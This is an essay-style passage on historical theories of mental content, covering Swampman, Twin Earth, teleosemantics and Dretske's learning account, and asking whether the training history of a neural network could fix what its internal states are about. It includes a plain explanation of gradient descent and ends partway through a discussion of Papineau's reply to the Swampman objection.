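# Does a neural network's content depend on its training history? Historical theories of content and the Swampman objection

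## Content, training and the Swampman case

In the philosophy of mind, historical theories of content hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's past. If such a theory is right, two beings could be identical molecule for molecule and still think different things because their histories differ, and one of them might not think at all. The best-known example is Swampman, which the American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced in 1987 as an accidental double of himself. Philosophers developed these theories for people and animals, but the same question arises for artificial neural networks. A network typically starts as a set of random numbers and gets nearly all its abilities from training, which is a kind of history.

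### Content and misrepresentation

The content of a state is what the state is about, or what it represents as being the case. Someone who thinks that blossoms are forming is in a state with the content *blossoms are forming*. The state is accurate if blossoms are forming and inaccurate otherwise. On the usual physicalist assumption, the state is a pattern of brain activity, distinct from the blossoms it is about. In an artificial network, the candidates for states with content are patterns of numbers.

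Being about something is an odd relation because the thing a state is about need not exist. The sun can shine on a garden only if both exist, but a child can love Santa although there is no Santa. A state can also be about one thing when something quite different caused it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing along the street and take it for a cat. The representation is a state of your brain. Its target, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper, but its content is *cat*. This mismatch between content and target is misrepresentation.

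A theory of content has to allow for mistakes like this one, and the simplest theories don't. If a state were about whatever caused it, your state would have been about the paper, and you would have made no mistake. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, and much of the appeal of historical theories is that they use the past to set a standard by which a present state can be wrong.

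Printed pages have content too, but it comes from the people who write and read them. It is harder to explain how anything could have content that doesn't come from an interpreter. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the internal states of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can be about the world in their own right, apart from the meaning that readers project onto the output. They separate this question from whether a model understands anything or has a mind; a system could have states with content and still lack both.

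### Surroundings and the past

Internalists hold that content depends only on properties of the thinker's body, such as the brain. Externalists hold that at least some content also depends on things outside the body. Two physically identical thinkers must therefore share all their contents if internalism is true, but they can differ in content if externalism is true.

The standard argument for externalism is a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet very much like Earth except that its lakes and seas are filled with a liquid whose complicated chemical formula, abbreviated to XYZ, differs from H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell this liquid from water. In 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to discover the difference, an English speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have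 been exact duplicates, down to their interior monologues. Yet the word "water" applied to H2O in the first man's speech and to XYZ in the second's. Other philosophers extended the point to thoughts, arguing that if the two men's sentences differ in meaning, so do the beliefs those sentences express.

Surroundings can be social as well as chemical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* retells the philosopher Tyler Burge's case of a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only the joints. According to Burge, if the same man were internally unchanged but lived in a community whose doctors used "arthritis" more broadly, he would have a different belief, and it would be true.

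The two water drinkers live in different places now and also learned to talk in different places. Either difference could explain why their words differ in meaning, so the case doesn't yet show that the past matters. We can separate these differences by imagining that the Earth speaker is moved to Twin Earth overnight. In the morning he looks at a glass of XYZ and says "here's a glass of water", and a native beside him says the same words about the same glass. Davidson considers speakers who have switched planets in this way and concludes that they are wrong. The traveller's word still means water because he learned it around water, so he is wrong and the native is right. Their bodies and surroundings match, so only their histories can account for the difference.

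Historical externalism is the view that content depends partly on a system's past, so two systems that are physically identical now can differ in content. An ahistorical theory makes content depend only on present facts about the system and its surroundings. Such a theory can still be externalist. For example, it could let the meaning of "water" depend partly on the liquid now in the nearby lakes, in which case the traveller's remark might be true.

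### Davidson's story

In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. His body breaks down into its elements, and entirely by coincidence the tree turns into his physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica moves exactly as he did, and no one can tell the difference. It leaves the swamp, meets his friends, seems to recognise them and appears to return their greetings in English. It moves into his house and seems to write articles on Davidson's own subject, radical interpretation, which is about how one could work out what a speaker means without already knowing any of the language.

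Davidson uses the words "seems" and "appears" because he holds that there is a difference between Swampman and himself. Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends, since it "never cognized anything in the first place", and it cannot know their names or remember the house. It also cannot mean what Davidson meant by "house", because it did not learn the sound in a context that would give it that meaning, or any meaning. More generally, Davidson does not see how the replica can mean anything by the sounds it makes, or have any thoughts.

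These verdicts are not equally secure. Leclerc (2005), in *Davidson's Externalism and Swampman's Troublesome Biography*, explains them with the notion of a rooted property, which a thing can have at a given time only if it also exists at some other time. Being divorced, remembering one's father and recognising a friend are all rooted in the past. Few would dispute these examples. A newly formed being has met nobody, so it cannot recognise anyone, even if a face looks familiar. Leclerc also counts knowing the meaning of a word as rooted, because speakers acquire that ability. An opponent can dispute this, since it is not obvious that a skill must have been learned in order to be a skill, and showing that a being cannot remember does not by itself show that it cannot think.

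Davidson uses Swampman to illustrate a conclusion that he takes himself to have reached on other grounds. He holds that causal interactions between people and things establish the basic connection between words and the world. If sightings of the moon, and nothing else, cause someone to hold a sentence true, then the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". Not every word gets its meaning so directly, and people can learn "moon" without ever seeing it, but he claims that all thought and language must have a foundation in such historical connections. Without them, an interpreter could not discover what anyone means. He says that "no science fiction or thought experiments are required" for this conclusion.

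Davidson says in a footnote that he is not ruling out thought in an object created accidentally or artificially. (He also credits the philosopher Stephen Stich there with a very similar example.) Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history that would make sense of the claim that it is speaking of things in the world, or remembering them. The barrier is therefore temporary and doesn't depend on what the thing is made of.

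The Swampman story appears in a paper about first-person authority, the fact that people usually know what they think without consulting evidence. Externalism seems to threaten this authority. If the chemistry of the local lakes helps settle what I believe, and I know no chemistry, then it seems I may not know what I believe. Swampman is meant to show, more directly than Twin Earth does, that physically similar beings can differ in what they mean. If they can, the question is whether people still have first-person authority.

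Davidson thinks we can know our own thoughts even if their content depends on their causes. He compares thoughts to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet sunburn is still a condition of the skin. In the same way, a thought can be in the head even though its causes help to make it the thought it is. Davidson admits that this comparison doesn't fully explain self-knowledge, because a doctor who examines only the skin cannot tell sunburn from an identical-looking burn with another cause. He responds by rejecting the idea that to think is to inspect an object in front of the mind. A speaker cannot sensibly wonder whether she generally applies her words to the right things, since whatever she regularly applies them to gives them their meaning. Leclerc restates this answer in terms of second-order thoughts, arguing that my belief that I believe something takes its content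 from the same circumstances as the belief itself, so their contents cannot fail to match, however little I know about those circumstances.

Critics later used the story against teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by the functions of states or of the mechanisms that produce and use them. In most versions, these functions come from past selection. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping because pumping is why hearts spread. Swampman's parts have no history of selection, so on these versions they have no functions and its states have no content. Many people find that incredible. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* opens by reporting an informal survey of its author's naturalistic colleagues, in which this case was the most important thing keeping them from adopting the theory. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that the intuition that Swampman's states have content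 is either unreliable or irrelevant.

Davidson held no theory of that kind, but the philosopher Ruth Millikan did, and she had published her own example of an accidental double in 1984, three years before his. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan compares the two passages and points out that they concern different pasts. Davidson worried that the replica had no personal history, since it had never dealt with houses or friends, while Millikan worried chiefly that it had no evolutionary history, although she argues that reference needs both.

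That distinction matters for machines because they have no biological evolutionary history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that any theory that bases content solely on evolution will struggle with language models, and asks whether learning or design could be the basis instead. To answer that, we need to know what a network's learning consists of.

### How a network gets its weights

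A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through many layers of calculation. In each layer, it multiplies numbers by other numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple function to each sum. The multipliers, together with some added constants, are called weights, and they determine what output the network produces for a given input. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than a hundred billion weights.

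Before training, a program sets the network's weights at random, within limits that keep the arithmetic stable, so the outputs are useless. Training uses a measure called the loss, a single number that is lower when the output is better. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each stretch of text it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the model, given the words before "Paris", assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 1.6. If the probability were 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1.

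The training program then works out the gradient, a list with one entry for each weight, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It changes all the weights at once by the rule

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. This method is called gradient descent, and the subtraction moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, developers average the gradient over many pieces of text for each step and use refined versions of the rule, but they repeat the same basic operation a very large number of times.

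Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The weights usually change after both correct and incorrect guesses, as long as the right token had a probability below one. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) simplifies this slightly by describing the algorithm as changing the weights when the guess was incorrect.

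Post-training is what developers do afterwards to turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. In one common method, people judge a model's responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to imitate their judgements by giving each prompt and response a single score. Further training then shifts the language model's weights towards responses that score well. The weights still change in small calculated steps, but these now depend on how the model's own output scores, and no longer only on what a writer put next.

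### Update history and data origin

"The network's history" can mean its update history or its data origin. Its update history is the sequence of numerical data and weight changes that produced its weights. Its data origin is the things in the world that caused the training data to be as they are. The two differ greatly for a language model. As *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the model operates only on numerical token identifiers, though these encode text that people could read. The people who wrote about Paris had mostly been there or had read others who had, but their experience affects the weight updates only through the numbers that encode their text.

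Suppose a harbour office logs the height of the sea every hour for ten years, and an engineer trains a small network to predict the next reading. Far inland, a random-number generator happens to produce the same figures in the same order, and a second engineer trains a network on them, using the same starting weights and procedure. Every loss, gradient and step is the same in the two runs, so the networks have the same update history and end up with identical weights. But their data origins differ, because the first set of figures came from measuring the sea and the second from a random-number generator. Conversely, if the first engineer shuffled the harbour readings before training, the update history would change but the data origin would stay the same.

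A historical theorist has to decide which of these pasts affects content. If only the update history does, the two harbour networks cannot differ in content, and it is hard to see how either could be about the sea. If data origin also does, one might be about the sea and the other not, but inspecting the weights or the numerical record of training would not reveal the difference.

This raises three questions about trained networks. The first is whether gradient descent is the right kind of history to give a state content, since philosophers designed their theories around natural selection and around children who learn words among the things the words name. The second is whether networks with identical weights can differ in content, as the harbour pair might. The extreme case is a swamp model, whose weights match those of a trained network by pure accident. The third question, which concerns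 Davidson's original subject of self-knowledge, is whether a system can know facts about its own past when its weights would be the same whatever had produced them.

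## The case that selection and learning fix content

We need to understand how a history could set a standard of correctness, and why causes and correlations alone do not, before we can judge whether gradient descent is the right kind of history.

### The disjunction problem

We have seen that a state can't simply be about whatever caused it on one occasion, or you could never mistake crumpled paper for a cat. On the crude causal theory, a state represents that a cat is present if and only if it is always caused by cats. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a small fox causes Joan to believe that there is a cat in front of her. Because a fox can cause this state, the theory can't give it the content *a cat is present*. Its content is instead something like *a cat or a small fox is present*, which is true, so the theory again implies that Joan made no mistake. The philosopher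 Jerry Fodor pressed this objection, known as the disjunction problem because the theory puts an "or" into contents that shouldn't have one.

Appealing to information instead of causes doesn't help. In the relevant sense, a state carries information about something if the two are statistically related. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. When she reaches left for an object on her right, we would naturally say that her visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet her visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, because the glasses rearrange those states without merging any of them. A state can also carry information about several things at once. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges carries information about an edge in the image,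 the boundary between two objects and a bit of texture, and the statistics don't determine which of these the cell represents.

A more promising repair is to say that a state is about whatever causes it in ideal conditions. In good light, the fox would not have fooled Joan. But *On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) repeats the objection that we can't tell which conditions are ideal until we know what the state means. If a state meant *cat in weak light*, good light would be the wrong condition for testing it. We need a standard of correctness that doesn't already depend on content, and teleosemantics takes one from biology.

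### From functions to errors

A heart's function is to pump rather than to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helps explain why hearts spread. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function, meaning a past effect of a trait that explains why organisms kept the trait or passed on copies of it. Karen Neander, one of the main defenders of teleosemantics, defined function more exactly for physiology. On her definition, an item's function is to do what earlier items of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and that led natural selection to favour the genes for the item.

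A heart's function depends on what earlier hearts did, so a heart that is too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping and can be said to malfunction. Saying this only compares the heart with the past effects that explain why it exists, and implies nothing moral. A function can also be one that is rarely performed. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, although fertilisation is their function. Some theorists count only recent selection, because a trait can lose its function. A penguin's flippers, for example, descend from limbs that selection once favoured for flight, but they no longer have the function of flying.

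Papineau also explains how to derive content from functions. If a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and has the function of achieving an end E, then R represents that condition C obtains, where C is the condition that ensures B will lead to E. R is false whenever C does not obtain.

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call (R), they look up (B), which helps them survive (E) if there is an eagle overhead (C). Suppose a monkey gives the call because of a fast-moving cloud. The call still means *eagle*, and is false, because looking up at clouds has never helped monkeys survive, so clouds don't help explain why monkeys have this call and respond to it as they do. On the crude causal theory, the call would instead mean *eagle or cloud*.

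A monkey's alarm call would mean *eagle* even if most such calls were false alarms. Papineau asks us to suppose that most are, and explains why selection might have produced monkeys that call so readily: a false alarm leads only to a needless glance, but missing an eagle can be fatal. A monkey that calls at a cloud may have nothing wrong with its eyes or brain. Its call is false only because the condition that made such calls useful, a nearby eagle, is absent.

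Success can also come by luck. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but its belief that there was water in the stream was false and did not do its own job of fitting the monkey's behaviour to water in that place. The example bears on critics' complaint that selection favours useful states whether or not they are true. Papineau replies that we have to ask whether the state produced the benefit in the way that selection favoured.

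### What the frog's eye tells the theories apart by

Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, and philosophers use both animals to test theories of content. When a frog sees such a thing, its visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Everyone in this debate agrees that the signal has helped frogs to survive. It helped because the frog's ancestors responded to something small and dark, caught it, digested it and went on to reproduce. Selection favoured this whole chain of events, so it is not obvious which part the signal is about.

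Millikan answers by looking at how the frog uses the signal. On her theory, a representation stands between a producer, here the visual system, and a consumer, here the tongue-shooting mechanism. The consumer's function is to supply the frog with food. The signal's content is whatever past signals had to match to explain why ancestral consumers succeeded in doing this. They had to match the presence of food, so the signal means something like *frog food here now*. It doesn't mean *small dark thing* or concern the light reaching the eye, because neither the darkness nor the light fed the frogs.

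On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents the cause that the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that some ancestors had, and no frog's eye was sensitive to nutritional value. The frog's visual system was sensitive to an object's size, darkness and motion, so the signal means *something small, dark and moving here*. Neander appeals to an asymmetry to explain why the signal represents the object rather than the light on the retina. Frogs responded to the object by responding to the light, and selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

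| What sets off the snap | Millikan's content: *frog food* | Neander's content: *small, dark, moving thing* |
|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | accurate | accurate |
| A small dark pellet that someone rolls past | inaccurate | accurate |
| An experimenter's hand, when the frog has brain damage | inaccurate | inaccurate |

The content Neander assigns fits the science of vision better. Perception researchers usually assume that the visual system represents objects' surface features first, and deeper properties such as edibility only later, if at all. Her theory also avoids a problem for Millikan's. Past snaps helped frogs only when the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was standing nearby, so Millikan's theory may seem to imply that the signal means *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan replies that the signal could have that content only if the frog's eye could detect some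 sign of infections and crows, and it can't. The reply may work, but it makes content depend on what the producer can detect as well as what the consumer needs, which brings Millikan's view closer to Neander's.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a harder case for Millikan. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which acquire, through a mutation, a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. These kimu climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped kimu avoid snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore means *no snorf here*, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to look at a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, and asks how else a tortoise could represent nutrition, which it can't see.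 On Neander's theory, the kimu's state means *red*.

Papineau's theory is closer to Millikan's, but for creatures with beliefs and desires he starts with the desires. A desire's content is the result that led selection or learning to favour it. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition under which actions based on it are guaranteed to satisfy the desires it works with. If I want food and go to the fridge because of a belief, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This account needs refinement because my success also depends on my beliefs about where the fridge is, and on conditions such as gravity about which I may have no beliefs. Papineau handles the other beliefs by first assigning truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs, then comparing sets that share a member.

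These disagreements are about what the content is, not whether it depends on history. Millikan and Neander both have to look at past frogs to find the answer, because examining the present frog and the pellet would not reveal it.

### Recruitment by learning

A frog inherits its prey detector, but most human concepts come from experience. The American philosopher Fred Dretske made learning central to his theory. In *Knowledge and the flow of information*, Dretske (1983) described beliefs as neural structures that had acquired an information-carrying role through learning. *Explaining Behavior* (1988) gives his fullest account of how this happens.

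Dretske's account begins with indication. One state indicates another if, given fixed background conditions, the first occurs only when the second does. Tree rings indicate a tree's growth in this sense. Indication cannot be false, because a state does not indicate something that is absent. To allow for error, Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, defines a representational system as one whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else. A tachometer, for example, has the function of indicating how fast a car's engine is turning. If its needle sticks, it no longer indicates the engine's speed, but it still has that function, and its reading is wrong.

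The tachometer got its function from the people who designed it, so it can't explain how content could arise without a designer. Dretske considered evolution as a source, but found a difficulty in certain marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured the magnets for doing both, so it doesn't settle which function they have. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature has definite contents about distant things only if it can learn an unlimited number of new ways of detecting them. By 1988 he seems to have dropped this as a general requirement, perhaps because it would rule out innate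 perception, but he still held that learning is necessary for the kind of content that explains what an animal does.

His basic case of learning is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage in which pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, sets out the account with three letters. F is the light's being on, C is an internal state of the rat, and M is the movement of pressing the bar. The process runs as follows:

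1. Before training, C occurs when the light is on, so C indicates F. But C has no connection with bar-pressing.
2. The rat presses the bar at various times, and gets food only if it does so while the light is on.
3. These rewards forge a link, so that C comes to cause M. They do so because C indicates F. If C had occurred at random, presses that followed it would have paid no better than others.
4. C now has a job in controlling the rat's behaviour, and it got that job by indicating F. It has therefore acquired the function of indicating F, and so represents that the light is on.

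Dretske calls this recruitment. Suppose that, after training, a stray reflection sets off C while the lamp is off. The rat presses the bar and gets nothing. C does not indicate the light this time, but training gave it the function of doing so, so the rat has misrepresented its situation. The rat's ancestors need never have encountered a lamp or a bar. Evolution made rats want food and able to learn, but this content came from the rat's own past.

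The third step also explains why Dretske insists that content must do some work. If I use a picture of a black horse to cover a hole in the wall, what the picture shows makes no difference to how well it covers the hole. In the rat, by contrast, what C indicated is the reason it came to control the bar-pressing. (Dretske called causes of this kind "structuring causes", and critics dispute whether they let content explain behaviour.)

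Stich doubts that recruitment picks out one content. When the light comes on, C also indicates that the lab has electricity, that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich is willing to exclude the electricity, but he sees no principled way to choose between *the light is on* and *pressing the bar will produce food*. As in the frog problem, the choice is between what the animal's senses respond to and what made the response useful.

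The surroundings in which an animal learns raise a further difficulty. Birds learn to avoid monarch butterflies because they taste foul. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs but, in Stich's example, lack their poison. A bird that learns where there are only monarchs acquires a state that indicates monarchs. Had it learned where both species were common, its state would indicate only *monarch or viceroy*. Different learning histories can thus give different contents to states that work the same way inside the bird, as historical externalism predicts. But Stich then imagines a region where viceroys gradually become rarer from one end to the other, and he thinks there is no principled way to say where along it the content changes.

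Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, turns these worries into a dilemma about how strict indication has to be. If indication requires that the probability of F, given C, was exactly 1 during learning, the content is fairly definite, but the animal cannot have made any mistakes while learning, which is unrealistic. If a lower probability is enough, the animal can have made mistakes, but too many things meet the standard. A bird's prey-catching state may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies in general, prey, and small dark specks, and rewards depend to some extent on all of them. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, likewise argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that point towards a better theory.

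These objections seriously weaken the claim that conditioning gives a state one precise content. They do less to show that it gives no standard of error, because a history of reward can rule out some applications of a state even if it leaves others undecided. If a dead leaf triggers the bird's avoidance state, the bird is wrong whether the state means *monarch* or *monarch or viceroy*. When the reflection fools the rat, the light is off and pressing the bar will produce nothing, so C is false on both of the readings that Stich finds hard to separate.

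### A network that tunes itself

Ryder objects to recruitment for a different reason, which is that people and animals can acquire new representations just by observing, without any reward. He proposes another way that learning gives states functions, and illustrates it with an imaginary machine that makes a mould of any object put into it, shrinks the mould and produces a small model. If the aeroplane *Spirit of St. Louis* goes in, a model of that plane comes out, and nobody has to intend to model that particular plane. The machine has the general function of copying the shape of whatever goes in, and this model gets its specific function from having that plane as its template. If a part falls off the machine and leaves a lump on the model's wing, the model is an inaccurate model of the plane.

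The content of a model therefore depends on how the machine works and on what it copied. A rock that happened to have the same shape as the plane would not represent it. Ryder suggests that the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a model-making machine that evolution designed, and that regularities in the world are its templates. He draws the details from a theory of learning called SINBAD ("Set of INteracting Backpropagating Dendrites").

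SINBAD is a theory about pyramidal cells, which make up 70 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the cortex. Each has several main dendrites, branching structures that receive signals from other cells. The theory holds that each dendrite adjusts its connections until it regularly contributes as much to the cell's activity as the others do. In a simple cell with two dendrites, one might receive a signal when a green ball is present and the other when a whistle sounds. If both happen at once, each dendrite may contribute 40 units, and nothing changes. But next time there may be a ball and no whistle, so the contributions are 40 and 0, and the first dendrite weakens its connection from the ball detector. Since balls and whistles are unrelated, the dendrites can never match for long, and both connections eventually fade.

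Suppose that the first dendrite also receives signals about beaks, and the second about feathers. Beaks and feathers do occur together, so the dendrites can match by relying on these signals, and the rule strengthens those connections. The two occur together because birds have both, through common ancestry, and the cell ends up responding to birds. Ryder calls things like birds sources of correlation, and argues that evolution favoured this kind of learning because tuning to such sources makes a brain very good at prediction. For example, a cell that receives many kinds of evidence for tigers can respond to a twitching tail or a footprint.

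Ryder concludes that a cell represents the source of correlation that explains how well its dendrites now match. *Neurosemantics*, his 2002 doctoral dissertation, puts the same point in terms of function: each cell has the function of corresponding to the source responsible for its tuning. This offers an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose a cell is gradually tuning to cats when a dog that looks like a cat in poor light sets it off. Three dendrites match and two do not. The learning rule makes one of the two a little more responsive to dogs, which makes the cell worse at matching overall, and later encounters with cats undo the change. The dog is part of the cell's causal history, but it does not help to explain the cell's success. The cell therefore represents cats, and it could already make errors while it was learning, which a strict reading of Dretske did not allow. If cats and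 dogs both explain the success, the cell is equivocal and confuses the two kinds.

SINBAD is a hypothesis about how the cortex learns, and it may be wrong. Ryder, in *Models in the Brain*, accepts that conclusions about the cortex's design must be tentative and treats SINBAD as only one version of the model-building idea. The philosophical proposal could survive with a different learning rule, but it would still need evolution or a designer, because a cell has the function of matching its source only if the cortex has the function of building models. A network that followed the same rule by accident would become tuned to birds without having the function of doing so.

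### Concepts that no ancestor had

Ryder points out that people can think about chess, even though nobody's ancestors survived because their brains mirrored its rules. Natural selection can't have acted directly on the concept of chess, so the concept's content must have some other source.

Dretske and Papineau treat learning as a kind of selection in its own right. For Dretske, reward can give a state the function of indicating something new, as it did in the rat. Papineau allows that a desire can get its content from results that recently rewarded the person. But some desires are too new to have had such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that John has combined concepts that already got their contents from their roles in other beliefs and desires. This reply still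 needs working out.

On Millikan's account, new items can inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. An octopus has mechanisms in its skin whose function is to produce camouflage. When it settles on seabed unlike any that an octopus has met before, the pattern on its skin may be new, but it still has the function of hiding the octopus there. Similarly, selection may have favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise faces. When you meet a new colleague, that mechanism produces a concept whose function is to recognise this person, even though none of your ancestors ever saw them. Ryder thinks his account of models is probably a special case of Millikan's idea.

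Neander offers a narrower theory, meant only for sensory and perceptual states. It doesn't apply to the concept of tomorrow, since no tomorrow has ever caused a thought. She would need a further theory to connect perception with concepts like that one. Concepts such as *quark* are hard for all these philosophers to explain. Quarks are everywhere, so a state can't come to be about them simply by having helped when they were present and failed when they were absent. According to the encyclopedia, rival naturalistic theories have not explained such concepts either.

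Some of these accounts say that learning gives states functions because it is a kind of selection, which requires the learning process to keep some states because of their effects. Others say that learned states inherit their functions, which requires the learner to already have a function, from evolution or from design. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory accepts both learning and design as sources of function, and the states of a network trained by gradient descent might get functions from either.

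## How historical theories answer Swampman

The critics who use Swampman against historical theories rely on an argument like this:

1. An exact physical duplicate of a thinker could come into existence by accident, with no history of selection, learning or design.
2. Some of the duplicate's states would have content.
3. If a historical theory is true, nothing without such a history could have states with content.
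4. Therefore, no historical theory is true.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender must reject at least one. Most deny that the duplicate's states have content. A defender can also deny that the theory covers merely imaginary beings, or refuse to accept that the story makes sense. The second premise also doesn't specify a time. It could be false in Swampman's first second and true an hour later, and some defenders think this makes the objection much weaker than it looks.

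### Denying that the duplicate thinks

*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor 1998) explains the reasoning behind the strictest answer with a medical case. Suppose Lalor has a heart attack because a clot has blocked an artery, and an accidental double of him appears at the same moment with the same blockage. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning, but no earlier hearts set a standard for how the double's pump should work. We could just as well judge it by the anatomy of a fictional species and conclude that the artery is fine and some other part is faulty. The same goes for the double's brain. If content requires a standard of correctness, and nothing sets one for a being without a history, then the double's states have no content.

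Millikan fully accepts this result. On her view, Swampman is not tall or short, or quick or slow, because we apply these words by comparing a creature with others of its biological group. If Swampman's brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking is.

This may be only a dispute about the word "thought". Ordinary thinkers have evolved ancestors, have dealt with the things they think about, and have brains wired to respond to those things. Since these features almost always go together, ordinary usage doesn't tell us what to call a being that has the wiring but no evolved ancestors or past dealings with those things. Neander's *Swampman Meets Swampcow* (1996) draws a parallel with biology. Biologists classify animals by descent, so an accidental duplicate of a cow would not be a cow, and nobody thinks this refutes biology. Millikan agrees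 about species, but she thinks that deferring to biologists' usage isn't enough and that we also need to know why it matters to classify things by their history.

Her answer relies on what she calls real kinds. The members of a real kind are alike for a good reason, so examining a few teaches us about the rest. A student who dissects one frog learns about other frogs, because frogs inherit copies of the same stock of genes and selection keeps weeding out harmful mutations. You and Davidson belong to one real kind, the human species. Davidson and Swampman also belong to a real kind, because they have the same inner structure. By examining Swampman, we could infer that Davidson speaks French with an accent, which we couldn't infer by examining you.

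But Millikan argues that no real kind contains both you and Swampman, except the kind that contains every physical object. We can soundly infer that because humans generally salivate, Davidson probably does, and so Swampman probably does too, but only because the story makes Swampman match Davidson. Nothing about humans in general explains what Swampman is like. Swamp people don't form a kind of their own either, because all they share is that each resembles some actual human, and a series of tiny molecular changes could turn any of them into the Eiffel Tower. Millikan concludes that the science of human psychology doesn't cover Swampman, and that its states are not beliefs or desires in the sense that ours are.

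Louise Antony's *Equal Rights for Swamp-persons* (1996) resists this conclusion with a medical example, in which an oncologist would be just as interested in treating a patient from the swamp as one from Dallas. *What really lives in the swamp?* (2025) develops a similar argument more fully. It imagines sending Swampman to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both laboratories use brain scans, reaction times and computer models to explain how their subject remembers things and finds its way around, and both attribute representations to it. If the two sets of explanations succeed equally well and in the same way, their success can't depend on a history of selection.

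This argument doesn't assume that Swampman has representations, so Millikan can't answer it by saying that Swampman belongs to the wrong kind. It works like an experiment in which a neuroscientist disables part of an animal's brain. If the animal still does a task in the same way, that part probably wasn't contributing to the task. The animal doesn't have to count as intact for us to learn from it how intact animals work. The Swampman story similarly removes the history of selection and leaves everything else in place.

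A historical theorist can reply that the laboratories would explain how Swampman moves but not why any of its movements is a mistake. *What really lives in the swamp?* answers that cognitive scientists explain patterns, such as an animal's reaching a place more often than chance would predict, and needn't describe these as successes in a sense that depends on selection. I think this is the central disagreement. If representations only have to explain such patterns, a theory of content doesn't need history. But if they also have to explain error, something must determine what counts as an error, and the story of the two laboratories doesn't show that present facts can do so.

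Millikan argues that a thinker's present state can't determine what its thoughts are about. Swampman's disposition to respond to Davidson's wife, for example, isn't enough to make its thoughts about her, because it would also respond to a convincing lookalike and might not respond to her in disguise. To exclude these cases, we have to say which circumstances count, and Millikan finds no principled way to do so without looking at the thinker's past. Specifying normal circumstances doesn't avoid the need to look at the past, because what is normal for a person's concept depends on how that person acquired it.

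### What an imagined case can refute

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson object that teleosemantics doesn't fit what we care about in a belief. Papineau (2001) retells a simplified version of their case in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*. Surgeons of the future use silicon implants to restore beliefs that patients can no longer form. A perfect replica of an implant forms by chance in the laboratory, and a surgeon uses it by mistake. The patient's beliefs work as well as ever. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant has no history of selection, so history doesn't seem to be what we care about in a belief.

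Papineau once replied to Swampman that a good theory may override a stray intuition. A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, made him doubt this by asking whether it would be all right to kill swamp people and eat them. Papineau first answered that they might still be conscious. But most people who eat meat accept the painless killing of conscious animals. They think humans are protected by their ability to make plans and form relationships, which a being whose states had no content would lack.

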